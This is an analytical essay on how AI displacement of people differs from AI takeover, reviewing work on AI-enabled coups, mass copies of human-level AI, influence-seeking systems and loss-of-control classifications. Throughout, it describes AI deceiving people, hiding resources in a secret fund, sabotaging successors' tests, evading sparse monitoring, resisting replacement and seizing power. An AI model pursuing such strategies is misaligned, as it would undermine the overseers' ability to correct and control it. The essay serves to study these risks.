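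The grading algorithm had great influence over pupils' lives, and no pupil could bypass it. But the government could get rid of it, and the algorithm did nothing to prevent this. So whether it passes the test depends on who is trying to override it, a pupil or a minister. The test may also be too broad. Drivers have to organise their behaviour around a traffic light, respond to its signals and obey it, but nobody thinks traffic lights compete with the council for power. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues could exclude traffic lights because they list further qualities of AI actors, such as learning from vast amounts of data and working in ways that even their designers do not fully understand. But the software that runs the freight company in version A could have all of those qualities and still do exactly what the shareholders want.

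A system that has influence but no goals of its own can therefore be politically important, but it isn't an independent actor. If the shareholders changed the software's target from profit to punctuality, software without its own goals would pursue punctuality, while the software in version B would find a way to keep buying computers.

The broader definition is still useful for deciding which systems need political checks. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues borrow from the American constitution, which divides power so that no institution can dominate the others. They suggest that communities should be able to veto AI systems, that an AI's authority to make decisions should expire unless someone renews it, and that the law might exclude AI from decisions such as criminal sentences and asylum claims. These checks could slow displacement whether or not the AI has goals, but they would do less against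 an AI that could ignore a veto.

### People who use AI to seize power

An AI could also be decisive in a seizure of power without gaining any itself. *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report by Davidson and co-authors, examines how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to take control of a country. They could replace soldiers, officials and workers who might refuse to cooperate with AI systems that obey one person.

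The report describes two further dangers. Someone could train AI systems to be secretly loyal to them, and those systems could pass the loyalty on to other systems they help build. A few people could also get exclusive access to AI that is better than any human expert at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers. Such a group might not need to control a whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening.

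In the report's fictional example, the head of a government AI project replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He has them build a secret loyalty to him into every later system, including those that run the army's drones and tanks. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with another country, the project head sends robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

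The robots in this story have enormous physical power, but they use it for a man who can tell them to stop. Although he dominates everyone else, humanity is not disenfranchised in Bales's sense. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) makes a similar distinction using a standard political science definition, under which a coup is an attempt by the military or other state elites to remove the head of government. Under this definition, AI systems can contribute to a coup, but coordination among them is not enough to make an event a coup.

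The same applies to less dramatic abuses of power. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) concludes that AI extends the reach of authoritarian practices, makes them cheaper and obscures who is accountable, but does not create them. If nobody can tell who ordered a system to monitor journalists, it will also be hard to tell whether a person ordered it or the system acted on its own.

### Finding out who is in charge

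A coup leader might also be wrong about who is in control. In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant imagines AI systems that are almost certain to end up in power but keep a human leader for a while because this is convenient for international politics. The leader believes the coup succeeded, and the participant asks whether this should count as a takeover by people or by AI.

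Military rulers called shoguns governed Japan for much of the period from the late twelfth century to 1868, while emperors kept the throne. A shogun took his title from the emperor, so keeping an emperor gave the government legitimacy. An AI whose authority came from a president could have the same reason to keep a president in office.

A leader who relied on AI to carry out a coup would be in a weak position from the start. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* notes that AI can increase a state's capacity while making its ruler dependent on AI agents and the companies that provide them. The leader could not easily ask people to supervise the AI, because most would oppose the coup. This would give a misaligned AI a good opportunity to take power for itself. One participant in the discussion argued that if the AI handed power to the leader after the coup, this would be evidence that it was aligned.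 Another replied that the AI might do so only because it still found people useful.

An AI's obedience to a leader is weak evidence of who holds power when both have the same goals. A better test would be an order that conflicts with the AI's goals, such as one to accept a replacement, give up its servers or restore the elected government. In 1221 the retired emperor Go-Toba called on Japan's warriors to overthrow the leader of the shogun's government. The government's army captured the capital and exiled him, which left little doubt that the government, rather than the imperial court, ruled Japan.

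Such a conflict might never occur if the AI also shaped what the leader wanted. *Who's in Charge?* warns that an AI may disempower a user, even if it means well, by substituting its own value judgments for the user's. A president who relied on one system for all information and advice might never think of giving an order it disliked. It would help to know whether the president had independent advisers, and whether the system's plans changed when the president's instructions did.

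An AI could refuse an order without acting for itself. A military system might refuse to surround a parliament because its designers had trained it to obey the law, much as Soviet officers refused to storm one in 1991. Whether the system was acting for itself would depend on whom it obeyed afterwards. The elected government would still be in charge if the system obeyed the parliament and the courts, but if it obeyed nobody, it would be an independent actor in control of an army.

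## Takeover without superintelligence, and displacement that leads to takeover

Displacement and takeover could each happen with or without superintelligence. An AI would not have to be superintelligent to control an army, because people might already have given it one. Published scenarios include takeovers by AI of roughly human ability, and also an obedient superintelligence under which people still lose their influence.

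Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI systems no more capable than people could overpower humanity if there were enough of them. Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, expects people to lose control of the future to superintelligent AI even if it does what its users and developers want. The more familiar cases are the gradual replacement that Kulveit and colleagues describe and Bostrom's superintelligence with goals of its own.

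| | AI serves its owners | AI pursues its own goals |
|---|---|---|
| Below superintelligence | Kulveit and colleagues: competing institutions replace people step by step | Karnofsky: hundreds of millions of human-level copies work together against people |
| Superintelligence | Mowshowitz: people voluntarily give obedient systems more and more power | Bostrom: a system with a decisive strategic advantage takes control |

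People lose control of their future in all four cases, so capability does not separate displacement from takeover, but it does affect how much help an AI would need. Bostrom's superintelligence could start with almost nothing, whereas a weaker AI would need numbers, money and access, and people would probably have to supply much of that first.

### Several hundred million copies

Stories about superintelligence often rely on what Bostrom calls cognitive superpowers, such as hacking software across the world, manipulating people and inventing weapons that no army can resist. Karnofsky instead imagines an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do, but no more.

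Training such an AI would take far more computing power than running it. Karnofsky bases his figures on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. He assumes that training takes 10³⁰ arithmetical operations and that each copy needs 10¹⁴ operations per second, so the computing power used for training could run one copy for

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years.

It could equally run 300 million copies for a year each. That is about 6% of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run on less computing power, which might increase their number to billions.

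The number of copies depends on the ratio between the two figures. If each copy needed a hundred times as much computing power, there would be three million copies, enough for a large army but not for a rival civilisation. In August 2026 Anthropic had roughly 30,000 agents, a ten-thousandth of Karnofsky's number.

People could try to switch off the servers if the copies rebelled, so Karnofsky thinks the copies would first need an "AI headquarters" where they could run safely. They might pay, deceive or threaten human allies, who could rent servers and buy land in their own names. The copies might also use security flaws to make a company's server farm look busy with profitable work while they used it for themselves. If they already operated an army's drones, they could defend territory. Governments might then hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

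Keeping the number of copies low would not remove the danger. If people built few human-level AIs and left most computers free for other uses, a single escaped AI could copy itself with little competition for servers. Carl Shulman calls this "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". But Karnofsky expects people to create the huge population of AIs themselves, because it is profitable, and to give it a role in company decisions and perhaps military equipment. People would keep adding more AIs because the systems would mostly behave well in the meantime.

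Karnofsky assumes that the systems want to overthrow humanity and will work together. He addresses whether they could succeed and leaves open how likely they are to try.

### A takeover without an attack

Something like this could happen in the world Davidson forecasts with his compute-centric framework, a model of how computing power drives AI progress. In that forecast, AI improves quickly but without sudden jumps. People hand large parts of the economy to millions of AI assistants of nearly human ability before any single system becomes far more capable than the rest.

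Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, helped develop several scenarios set in that world. In one, the systems have almost the goals that people intended. One system wants people to feel pleasure and would drug them, while another wants their lives to have meaning and keeps giving them challenges. These flaws appear only in unusual conditions, so people either miss them or use the systems anyway, as medieval lords used serfs without thinking the serfs loved them.

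The systems eventually control most of the economy. Because their goals differ, they use existing laws and markets to deal with one another, and the same laws protect people. People end up in a position somewhat like that of Native Americans in the United States today, with legal rights and some self-government but little wealth or power. Kokotajlo gave something like this only about a 5% chance of working.

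In a worse version, the laws stop protecting people. Native Americans kept some land and rights partly because some settlers sympathised with them, partly because another war would have done the settlers too much harm, and partly because other minorities feared that they would be next. AI systems might have no sympathy for people, and people could do them less damage as machines took over factories and armies. That leaves the fear of being next, which would protect people only if some AI systems thought their own rights depended on people's rights. If every copy of a company's model had the same goals, there might be only three to ten factions, which could make treaties with one another that left people out.

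People might see this coming and still fail to stop it. Native leaders often invited Europeans into their wars because they were losing, and their enemies then had to find European allies too. For the same reason, the United States and China could adopt AI systems they do not trust.

This scenario would look like displacement for most of its course. The systems might never attack, since people would already have given them most of what they needed. It becomes a takeover in the sense used here once the systems use their position to stop people from taking power back.

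### Cooperation and early warnings

Karnofsky's copies win because they act together, but AI systems with different goals might threaten one another's goals as much as people would. If one system's goal was to turn all available matter into paperclips and another's was to turn it into pencils, at most one could succeed. Even a new version of a model could threaten the old version if developers had changed its goals. Each system would have a reason to report the others, because doing so would remove a rival and win people's trust.

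A simple model shows how waiting could also become risky. Let *P* be an AI's chance of being able to defeat humanity at a given time, and let *N* be the number of equally strong AI systems that would then fight over the result. The AI's chance of coming out on top is

*S* = *P* ÷ *N*

Suppose *P* starts at 1% and *N* at 1. If *P* doubles each year while *N* grows by 50%, then after six years *P* is 64%, *N* is about 11, and *S* has risen from 1% to 5.6%, so the AI does better by waiting. If instead *P* grows by 50% a year while *N* doubles, *S* falls below 0.2% over the same period, and the AI would have done better to attack at the start, even with a 99% chance of failure. In that case, people would see a series of failed attacks by weak systems and could improve their defences.

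But the model assumes that each AI wants everything and that only one can win. Systems with limited goals could share the gains, and any number of copies with identical goals would count as one competitor. Karnofsky therefore doubts that a balance of power among companies and governments would help much if the AI systems on every side were willing to coordinate against people.

Early failures would not necessarily lead people to stop, either. Karnofsky compares AI systems to a population under a government it hates, which mostly avoids hopeless revolts but can start fighting very quickly when it sees a chance. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that the first real incidents of serious but containable loss of control occurred that year, all beginning with agents that AI companies were using internally. Misaligned agents tried to hack government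 websites and other companies. People did catch these weaker systems, which partly supports the objection, but AI companies have continued to give agents more of their work.

Another objection is that AI may not stay near human ability for long. *The Problem*, an essay on the dangers of superintelligence, predicts that weak AI will have a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills and that strong AI will be far beyond the human range. If the change is quick, superintelligence would in practice be the boundary between displacement and takeover, because weaker systems would have little time to take over. A commenter on the essay replied that superintelligence would arrive in a very different world if AI had already been about as good as people at programming, AI research and computer security for several years. So far, the agents of 2026 fit the commenter's picture better, since they do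 much of the programming at leading laboratories but still need people to choose their goals, though they are not evidence of how long that stage will last.

### Obedient superintelligence

In the most hopeful of the scenarios set in Davidson's world, millions of superintelligent systems could each design a weapon able to destroy the world. Before AI became that capable, people asked systems they controlled to find a way to prevent this, and the method works, although nobody understands how. An elected government still exists and the systems still listen to it, so people may still have a say even though they have lost nearly all their roles in running things.

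In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson accepts that people would do almost none of the work or decision-making, but he thinks such a world could be good. He compares leaving people in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions, and writes that refusing to hand control to aligned AI could be "a grave mistake". He suggests that even if competition became ferocious, leaders could wait in a bunker and later control whatever their AI delegates had won.

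Mowshowitz expects the same technical success to have the opposite result. People would give the systems more power in a vicious cycle, until AI controlled the future and a growing share of its resources, and he thinks people would be unlikely to survive this for long. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, told Wiblin in an interview that even if everyone's personal AI were perfectly aligned with its user, ordinary competition could still produce a race to the bottom.

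This could happen to two rival freight companies. Each owner asks a faithful superintelligence whether to keep human managers, and each is truthfully told that the company will go bankrupt if it keeps them and its rival does not. Both owners therefore dismiss their managers. An agreement to keep human managers would solve the problem, and Davidson thinks AI would make agreements easier. Mowshowitz's forecast is more plausible where thousands of companies have to agree than where two governments do.

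People living under a superintelligence might not know which cell in the bottom row of the table described their situation, because an AI's obedience is weak evidence of its goals until it receives an order that conflicts with those goals.

### Getting what can be measured

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) connects the two columns of the table. In Part I, society gets better at reaching goals it can measure and worse at reaching the goals it cares about. In Part II, some AI systems start to seek influence for themselves.

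Machine learning improves by trial and error, so it favours tasks where success can be tested quickly. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and see which ones work. It is much harder to help Bob decide whether electing Alice would produce the kind of society he wants, because no quick test shows whether the help succeeded. Similarly, it is easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and easier to increase a person's wealth on paper than their control over resources.

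At first, people notice when a measure goes wrong and correct it. As the economy becomes more complicated, they need AI to make the corrections, and that AI also works towards something measurable. The police might create a false sense of security and hide their failures. Advisers might merely convince investors who wanted to change the world with their profits that they had done so.

People would really be getting richer for a while, so there might be no moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper". People lose control of the future without any system needing to seek power, much as in the account Kulveit and colleagues gave six years later.

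### Systems that seek influence

Part II starts with how developers train AI. They try out a vast number of behaviors and keep those that score well. Some of these might aim at influence, and scoring well helps a system that seeks influence because developers will then use it more widely. Its results could look the same as those of a system that aims only to do its job.

Christiano does not know how often training would produce such systems. The argument that power helps achieve almost any goal suggests they could be common. But training changes systems gradually, so a system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough for seeking influence to improve its score.

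Testing could make matters worse if it rewarded AI systems for seeming honest. People would need to understand more than the systems did to catch those that were only pretending. Once AI could outthink people, testing would also have to rely on AI, and the systems doing the testing might seek influence too.

The changes in Part I prepare the way for this in five steps:

1. Companies and governments give AI systems more work and authority because their measured results are good.
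2. As the measures become less reliable, people find it harder to distinguish a helpful system from one that seeks influence.
3. Systems that seek influence make themselves useful and look harmless, so they gain customers, money and a say in policy.
4. People hand the checking to AI as well, because they can no longer keep up with what it has to check.
5. Society comes to depend on the systems so heavily that it could not recover if many of them failed together.

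After the fifth step, the same goals lead to different behaviour. A system that seeks influence has behaved well because people could replace it. Once they cannot, it may gain more by ignoring them. In the earlier example of an AI searching for prime numbers, takeover became the better choice when it had more than about a 79% chance of success. Displacement could raise the chance above that level without making the AI more capable or changing its goals.

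Christiano expects the break to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. In this scenario, which he calls "going out with a bang", a few systems stop behaving as intended, which adds to the disruption and causes others to fail. The systems don't need to have agreed on a plan, so difficulty cooperating hinders them less than it does the AI copies in Karnofsky's scenario.

A takeover could also happen quietly. Military leaders might give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it, as do the forces they send in response. In a comment on *What failure looks like*, Shulman said that such descriptions can mislead readers into imagining a takeover without armies. He argued that by that time any effective army would consist of robots, and people could not resist it.

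In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano argued that people could not simply reverse the process. After delegating work to something like 100 billion AI employees, they would have no other way to get it done. AIs would also be doing almost everything in the world, and they would not want people to change course and could stop them.

The argument is weakest between its second and third steps. Poor measures make it easier for influence-seeking systems to survive, but that does not mean training will produce any. Christiano also sees no clear distinction between a system whose measure has broken down completely and one that was never pursuing the measure. For example, an automated company that steals its customers' money might be maximising recorded profit in a way nobody foresaw, or it might be taking the money for some other purpose.

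### Handing over AI research

This sequence may occur first at AI companies. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, which studies deception and loss of control in AI, call the transfer of AI research from people to agents a "handoff". Agents first take over the work, then reviewing it, and finally decisions such as what to study and whether to release a model. The handoff of decisions has advanced least.

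The pressure to remove people grows as fewer of them remain. Suppose a project has ten stages that each take a person ten days, and AI finishes a stage almost instantly. Automating the first stage cuts the total from 100 days to 90, but automating the ninth cuts it from 20 days to 10, which doubles the speed. Anthropic reports that its Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input, so removing the wait could make them up to five times as fast.

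Review has already changed a great deal. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity each week, and people read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people review about one record in a million overall, or fewer. A well-chosen sample of 50 could still reveal a common problem, but it would be much less likely to reveal a rare one that the monitors had missed.

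A misaligned agent in this position could influence the training of its successor or sabotage the tests meant to find the successor's faults. The successor might then be more capable but still misaligned, and would help build the next system. Pistillo and colleagues call this a "misalignment cycle". They say the risk does not depend on an intelligence explosion, although one would leave people less time to notice and respond.

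This displacement would look harmless from inside the company, because each transfer of work would speed up research and the directors would keep their authority. The cycle needs a misaligned agent to start it, and Pistillo and colleagues give reasons to expect one but do not prove that it would arise. The company would already have given such an agent an employee's access, so it would not have to break in.

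### Vulnerability and a trigger

Earlier work from Apollo Research extends this to society as a whole. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compared definitions of loss of control, which broadly means that people can no longer effectively direct or stop an AI. They found no agreement on how capable the AI must be. Some researchers suggest it must be more intelligent than people, others refer to superintelligence, and Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine".

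The definitions also differ on whether it matters that control can be regained. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which could include a present-day AI that cheats on a test. The *International AI Safety Report* requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. People who agree on the facts of an incident could therefore disagree about whether anyone had lost control.

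Stix and colleagues focus more on what people allow AI to do than on a capability threshold. They distinguish an AI's means of acting from its permission to use them. For example, a system might be able to open a social media site but not have permission to post there. They expect that as AI becomes more useful, companies and governments will give it more of both, including in defence and critical infrastructure.

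The result could be a "state of vulnerability", in which a capable AI has enough access and resources to cause loss of control, or could get them without help, and only a trigger is missing. An AI could bring this about by exploiting security flaws. People could also bring it about by accepting more risk to get more useful systems or to keep up with competitors. Stix and colleagues exclude human disempowerment from their study because it is too uncertain, but the second route closely resembles displacement.

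The trigger could be misalignment or a malfunction. Users of two early language models found that a rare string of characters produced strange answers. When they asked one model what the string meant, it explained the word "distribute". This was harmless in a conversation, but a similar fault could be disastrous in a system that ran a power grid. Carlsmith's "global vulnerability condition" concerns AI that could choose to seize power, but a malfunctioning system could cause a disaster without having any goals. If it blacked out a continent, people would have lost control even though no AI had taken over.

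Stix and colleagues think a society in this state would very probably lose control eventually, because nobody can guarantee that a system will never malfunction. If each deployment of an AI has the same independent chance *q* of triggering a disaster, the chance of getting through *n* deployments without one is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If *q* is 0.1%, the chance of getting through 1,000 deployments is about 37%.

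But the yearly risk could fall. If it were 1% in the first year and halved every year after that, the total would stay below 2% however long the vulnerability lasted. Disaster becomes nearly certain only if safeguards improve too slowly. Stix and colleagues allow for this, arguing that testing, monitoring and emergency plans might hold off the trigger indefinitely.

### Two scenarios or two stages?

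On one view, displacement is the early part of a takeover. Christiano describes a "rapid phase transition" from Part I to a world where people have lost all control. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* has said they are interested in the process in large part because they believe it makes takeover more likely, as an arms race would, though the paper has little on the connection.

Davidson also doubts that gradual disempowerment is an important distinct risk. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* he treats it mainly as a way of understanding misalignment and the concentration of power, partly because he doubts that mild misalignment would last. Systems aligned enough to help with alignment research would make their successors better aligned. If systems were too misaligned to help, they might sabotage the work and pretend to be aligned, which would bring back the ordinary danger of takeover.

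On the other view, each scenario can happen without the other. People lose control in Christiano's Part I even if no influence-seeking system appears. Conversely, he thinks that if AI improved fast enough, the same problems could arise inside a single laboratory, before the rest of society depended on AI.

People might also interrupt the sequence. Jedlička, borrowing an image from the historian Alex Roland, says that a new technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. He expects AI's development to branch, reverse or change suddenly as people react to it. A revolt that forced companies to take decisions back from AI could end displacement before any takeover. But if people had already forgotten how to run things without AI, the revolt could be the disruption that Christiano fears.

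The case for treating these as two scenarios is stronger, provided we recognize that displacement can make takeover much easier. Displacement gives AI systems access, money and authority, and it weakens the people who might stop them. It does not give the systems goals of their own. Those would have to come from flaws in training or from someone who put them there. If the next software update in version A of the freight company gave the AI systems goals that nobody intended, the shareholders could soon be in the situation described in version B.

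## How published classifications sort the same cases

Researchers have published many classifications of the dangers of AI, and the same event can fall into different categories depending on which one a reader uses. Four test cases show where they differ:

1. Mass unemployment with human owners: AI does nearly all paid work. People own every company and can overrule its software, though most people own very little.
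2. Autonomous firms: AI runs companies that trade mostly with each other. Each company tries to produce as much as possible, and little of the output reaches people.
3. Unchecked advice: A government follows AI advice on almost everything. Officials have lost the ability to check it, and the AI has never disobeyed an order.
4. The secret fund: An AI that keeps a company's accounts diverts money into a fund that only it can use, for a purpose nobody gave it.

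Mass unemployment with human owners is displacement, and the AI with the secret fund is becoming an independent actor. The other two cases are harder to place because their descriptions don't include whether anyone could still overrule the AI or what it would do if they tried.

### Goals, speed and the number of AIs

In 2021 the researchers Sam Clarke and Sammy Martin compared seven published stories of AI takeover. They say a takeover has happened when AI systems make the most consequential decisions about the future and have goals that are undesirable by human standards, even if no AI has seized anything. This definition is broader than the one used so far, and it covers Part I of Christiano's account, in which people slowly lose control to systems that pursue measurable targets.

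Clarke and Martin distinguish the stories by whether AI capabilities increase suddenly, whether one AI or many take over, and how the goals went wrong. In outer misalignment, training rewards the wrong thing and the AI learns it, as when a system trained to reduce reported crime discourages people from reporting crimes. In inner misalignment, the AI learns something other than what training rewarded, as the coin-collecting agent did.

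The speed of AI's rise and the number of AI systems involved can vary separately. In the best-known story, a single AI rapidly becomes superintelligent in a world much like today's. Critch's "flash economy" is just as fast but has several superintelligent systems, which divide the Earth into cone-shaped sectors to avoid fighting one another. In the first year many people get free housing and food, and by the second year they depend on the machines and cannot stop them. Kokotajlo's story is slower but still ends with one winner. Many AI systems spread through the economy until one buys enough extra computing power to pull ahead of the rest.

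The autonomous firms test case resembles another of Critch's stories, the "production web", in which many systems slowly come to run the economy and maximise output. As in ARCHES, the systems eventually use up what people need to survive.

Clarke and Martin treat outer misalignment as a matter of degree. They compare the measures that developers train an AI on to a window through which it sees the world, and the AI tries to make the view look good. If the window is wide, with many measures and a lot of human feedback, improving the world may be the easiest way to improve the view. In Part I of Christiano's account, the window is wide, and they guess there is about an even chance that the AI systems would leave some people alone. In the production web, the window shows only output, and they think extinction is the only likely outcome.

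One advantage of a narrow window is that people get more warning. For example, a factory's AI might collude with its auditors to report revenue that does not exist, and people might discover the fraud while they could still act. Better measures would prevent many such incidents, so the decline could go on longer before anyone noticed.

All seven stories involve highly capable agents with undesirable goals, so the comparison has no category for people who lose their jobs to software that works as intended. Carlsmith draws the line at whether misaligned systems end up seeking power. If they do, he commented, he meant his own analysis to apply to basically all of these situations, whether they are fast or slow and involve one AI or many.

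### Who or what is responsible

*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2020) describes three perspectives on AI rather than three kinds of event. The superintelligence perspective is about an agent far more capable than people. The ecology perspective is about many kinds of AI systems, some of which act like agents and others more like services or corporations. One example is Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*, in which machine agents displace people economically without a superintelligence ever taking over. In the third perspective, AI is a general-purpose technology, like steam power or electricity, which could lower wages or make surveillance cheaper even if no single system was remarkable.

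The perspectives are compatible. Someone who worries mainly about superintelligence might use the general-purpose technology perspective to predict what politics and the economy will look like when superintelligence arrives.

Dafoe also separates structural risks from misuse and accidents. Someone close to the harm could have prevented misuse or an accident by being better intentioned or more careful. The combustion engine led to urban sprawl, strategic bombers and climate change, and it is hard to blame any one person or group for these structural effects. Mass unemployment would also be a structural harm, since no single manager who replaces three planners with software would have caused it.

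Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, also sort risks by responsibility. The risk is misuse when people deliberately use AI to cause harm, and misalignment when the AI pursues goals that conflict with what people intended. Systemic risks come from the way AI fits into economies and governments, and can arise without any AI system behaving badly. Of all the classifications, this one comes closest to separating displacement from takeover, because it puts power-seeking under misalignment, and mass unemployment and dependence on AI under systemic risks.

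It also separates the cause of a risk from its severity, so a systemic risk can be as bad as a misaligned superintelligence. But Grey and Segerie warn that the categories overlap, and cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which did not fit neatly into any one category.

*The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a similar division. It lists five risks. According to Quartz, autonomy comes first, followed by misuse by individuals, misuse by states and economic disruption. Autonomy risks involve AI systems that develop unpredictable or misaligned goals. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei expected a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" within a year or two and warned of massive job losses. Capability therefore does not separate autonomy from economic disruption in his list, since obedient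 systems could put as many people out of work as equally capable disobedient ones.

### Sudden events and slow collapse

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes risks by how the catastrophe unfolds. A decisive risk is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by superintelligence, that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. An accumulative risk is a series of smaller disruptions that weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse it cannot recover from. Climate change is similar, because individual greenhouse gas emissions seem minor but together can do irreversible damage.

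Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative kind with a "perfect storm" set in 2040. AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few new ones have appeared, because AI systems also maintain and improve themselves. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible. Criminals use hacked household appliances to attack power grids, and citizens censor themselves because they assume the government is watching. Society might survive any one of these problems, but together they leave it too weak to survive the next shock.

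Decisive and accumulative risks do not correspond exactly to takeover and displacement. The AI with the secret fund might save for ten years and then use the money to seize power in a week. The perfect storm also builds slowly and ends abruptly, but no AI plans it. Displacement might also fit neither category. The comfortable country whose voters could not close their airport might carry on for centuries, with no abrupt event and no build-up to collapse.

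### Whether people gave up control

Some researchers divide loss of control into an active form, in which AI systems undermine human control, and a passive form, in which people give it up by relying on AI. Bengio and colleagues classify loss of control as a kind of malfunction, and their section on it covers only the active form. A footnote distinguishes the passive form and refers to a section on human autonomy, which partly covers similar scenarios. But that section is mainly about individuals, such as people who stop thinking critically because they rely on a chatbot or who become emotionally dependent on one, rather than institutions, such as a ministry that cannot check its software. Bengio and colleagues place the autonomy section and a separate section on job losses under systemic risks.

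The writing group included people who know the subject, among them Douglas and Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, as well as Davidson, Stix and Kasirzadeh. The omission is more likely because Bengio and colleagues narrowed this edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, has the opposite rule. It is meant to complement the *International AI Safety Report*, and Bengio sat on its steering committee, but it counts both active and passive loss of control if there is no clear path to regaining it. It also says control could be lost gradually, as AI systems acquire more economic, cultural and governmental influence, or because people deliberately release highly autonomous systems.

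The two documents appeared within six months of each other and share several contributors, but "loss of control" refers to a different set of events in each.

### What experts expect

*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) sorts predictions about AI into three doctrines. Under the dominance doctrine, whoever builds superintelligence first will be able to control it and use it to dominate everyone else. Under the extinction doctrine, people will lose control of superintelligence and probably die out or be permanently disempowered. Under the replacement doctrine, AI will do some or nearly all of people's work, but states and markets will survive, and people will still take part in the economy, if only as consumers and owners of capital.

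Amadori and colleagues' replacement and extinction doctrines do not fully match displacement and takeover, despite the similar names. They include *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, in the extinction doctrine, along with scenarios in which people gradually hand control to superintelligent AI. They put the "intelligence curse", an idea from Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, under replacement. Both arguments compare AI with oil wealth, which makes rulers less dependent on their citizens. The arguments describe similar causes but fall under different doctrines because their outcomes differ in severity and permanence.

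An expert can also fit more than one doctrine. Amodei signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, which fits the extinction doctrine. Amadori and colleagues also cite him when they describe hopes that democracies will stay ahead in AI, which is a dominance view. They use one of his earlier essays as an example of the replacement doctrine, because it imagines AI automating most jobs without completely upending the economic and political order.

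### The four cases in each classification

Few of these authors discuss the exact test cases, so most of the entries below apply their definitions to a new example.

| Classification | Mass unemployment with human owners | Autonomous firms | Unchecked advice | Secret fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke and Martin | Not a takeover | Slow takeover by many AIs | Takeover if the AI's goals are undesirable | Not yet a takeover |
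| Dafoe | General-purpose technology | Ecology | General-purpose technology or ecology | Superintelligence or ecology, depending on how capable the AI is |
| Grey and Segerie | Systemic | Systemic, possibly also misalignment | Systemic | Misalignment |
| Amodei | Economic disruption | Economic disruption, or autonomy if the goals are misaligned | Autonomy if the goals are misaligned | Autonomy |
| Kasirzadeh | Can contribute to accumulative risk | Accumulative if it leads to collapse | Accumulative if it leads to collapse | Decisive if a superintelligence uses it for a sudden attack |
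| Bengio and colleagues | Systemic: labour market | Passive loss of control | Passive loss of control | Misalignment; active loss of control if people cannot easily regain control |
| Singapore Consensus | An effect on society to measure | Loss of control if there is no clear way back | Loss of control if there is no clear way back | Loss of control if there is no clear way back |
| Amadori and colleagues | Replacement | Replacement while people remain owners or consumers | Extinction if the AI is superintelligent | Extinction if the AI is superintelligent |

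None of the classifications treats mass unemployment as a takeover if the owners are human, but they disagree about how much harm it could do. The replacement doctrine rules out human extinction by definition. Grey and Segerie give mass unemployment as an example of a catastrophe that could affect millions or billions of people but from which humanity would generally recover. Dafoe points out that a harm can also matter because it makes a worse one more likely, as smoking makes cancer more likely. A society with extreme inequality and few jobs might be less able to cooperate against a dangerous AI, even if the unemployment itself threatened nobody's survival.

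### When a secret fund becomes a loss of control

Most classifications put the secret fund with misaligned or rogue AI, but they differ on how serious it must be to count as a loss of control or a takeover. Suppose the fund holds $50,000 and the company's bank could freeze it tomorrow. The AI is misaligned, but Bengio and colleagues would not call this a loss of control, because they reserve the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Clarke and Martin would not call it a takeover, since an AI with $50,000 does not make the most consequential decisions about the future. The Singapore Consensus would treat the theft as an early warning, because its list of capabilities that could undermine control includes earning or seizing money without human help.

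If the AI later had $50 billion spread across hundreds of companies, and nobody could find most of the money, the theft might qualify as a loss of control. It would still not necessarily be a takeover, and the AI's abilities might not have changed in the meantime.

An ordinary accounting program that steals is hard to place in classifications that depend on capability. The extinction doctrine, for example, concerns superintelligence, so it has no obvious place for such a program. None of the eight classifications uses ownership of money as its main dividing line, although money would let this AI rent its own servers and keep running after being dismissed.

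### Whose goal is it to produce more?

The classifications disagree about the autonomous firms because nobody has specified whether maximising output is the owners' goal or the AI's. Two mining companies might extract the same amount of copper, sell it to the same AI-run factories and have identical accounts. At the first, the shareholders asked the software to maximise output and could tell it to stop. At the second, the software learned to maximise output in training and would hide its records from any shareholder who tried to cut production.

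The shareholders' mine is a case of displacement. The AI at the other mine has its own goals, and it would be an independent actor if it could also keep its money and equipment when the shareholders objected. Clarke and Martin count the production web as a takeover without considering whether the AI has its own goals or could keep its resources, because their test is whether the systems that make the important decisions have undesirable goals. Amodei would put the shareholders' mine under economic disruption and the other under autonomy. Dafoe would put both in the ecology of AI systems.

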